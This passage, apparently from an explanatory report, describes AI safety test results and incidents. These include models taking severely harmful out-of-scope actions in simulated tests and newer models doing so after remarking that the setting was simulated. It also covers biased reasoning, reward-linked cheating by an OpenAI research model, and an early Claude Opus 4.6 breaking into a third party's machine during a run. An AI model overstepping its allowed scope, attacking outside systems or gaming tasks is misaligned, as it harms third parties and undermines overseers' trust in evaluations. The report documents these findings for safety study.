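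Anthropic compared models on simulated tests that they could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to real systems, partly because the newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated.

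Anthropic could not trace the biased reasoning to a single cause. It found examples in training, but they did not become more common as training went on, unlike the cheating that OpenAI found. There is therefore less reason to blame training rewards for Claude's biased reasoning than for the cheating by OpenAI's research model.

In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, which made the task impossible. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented this. It tried seven more times, and during the same run it broke into a third party's machine. That attack might not have happened if the model had been able to stop.
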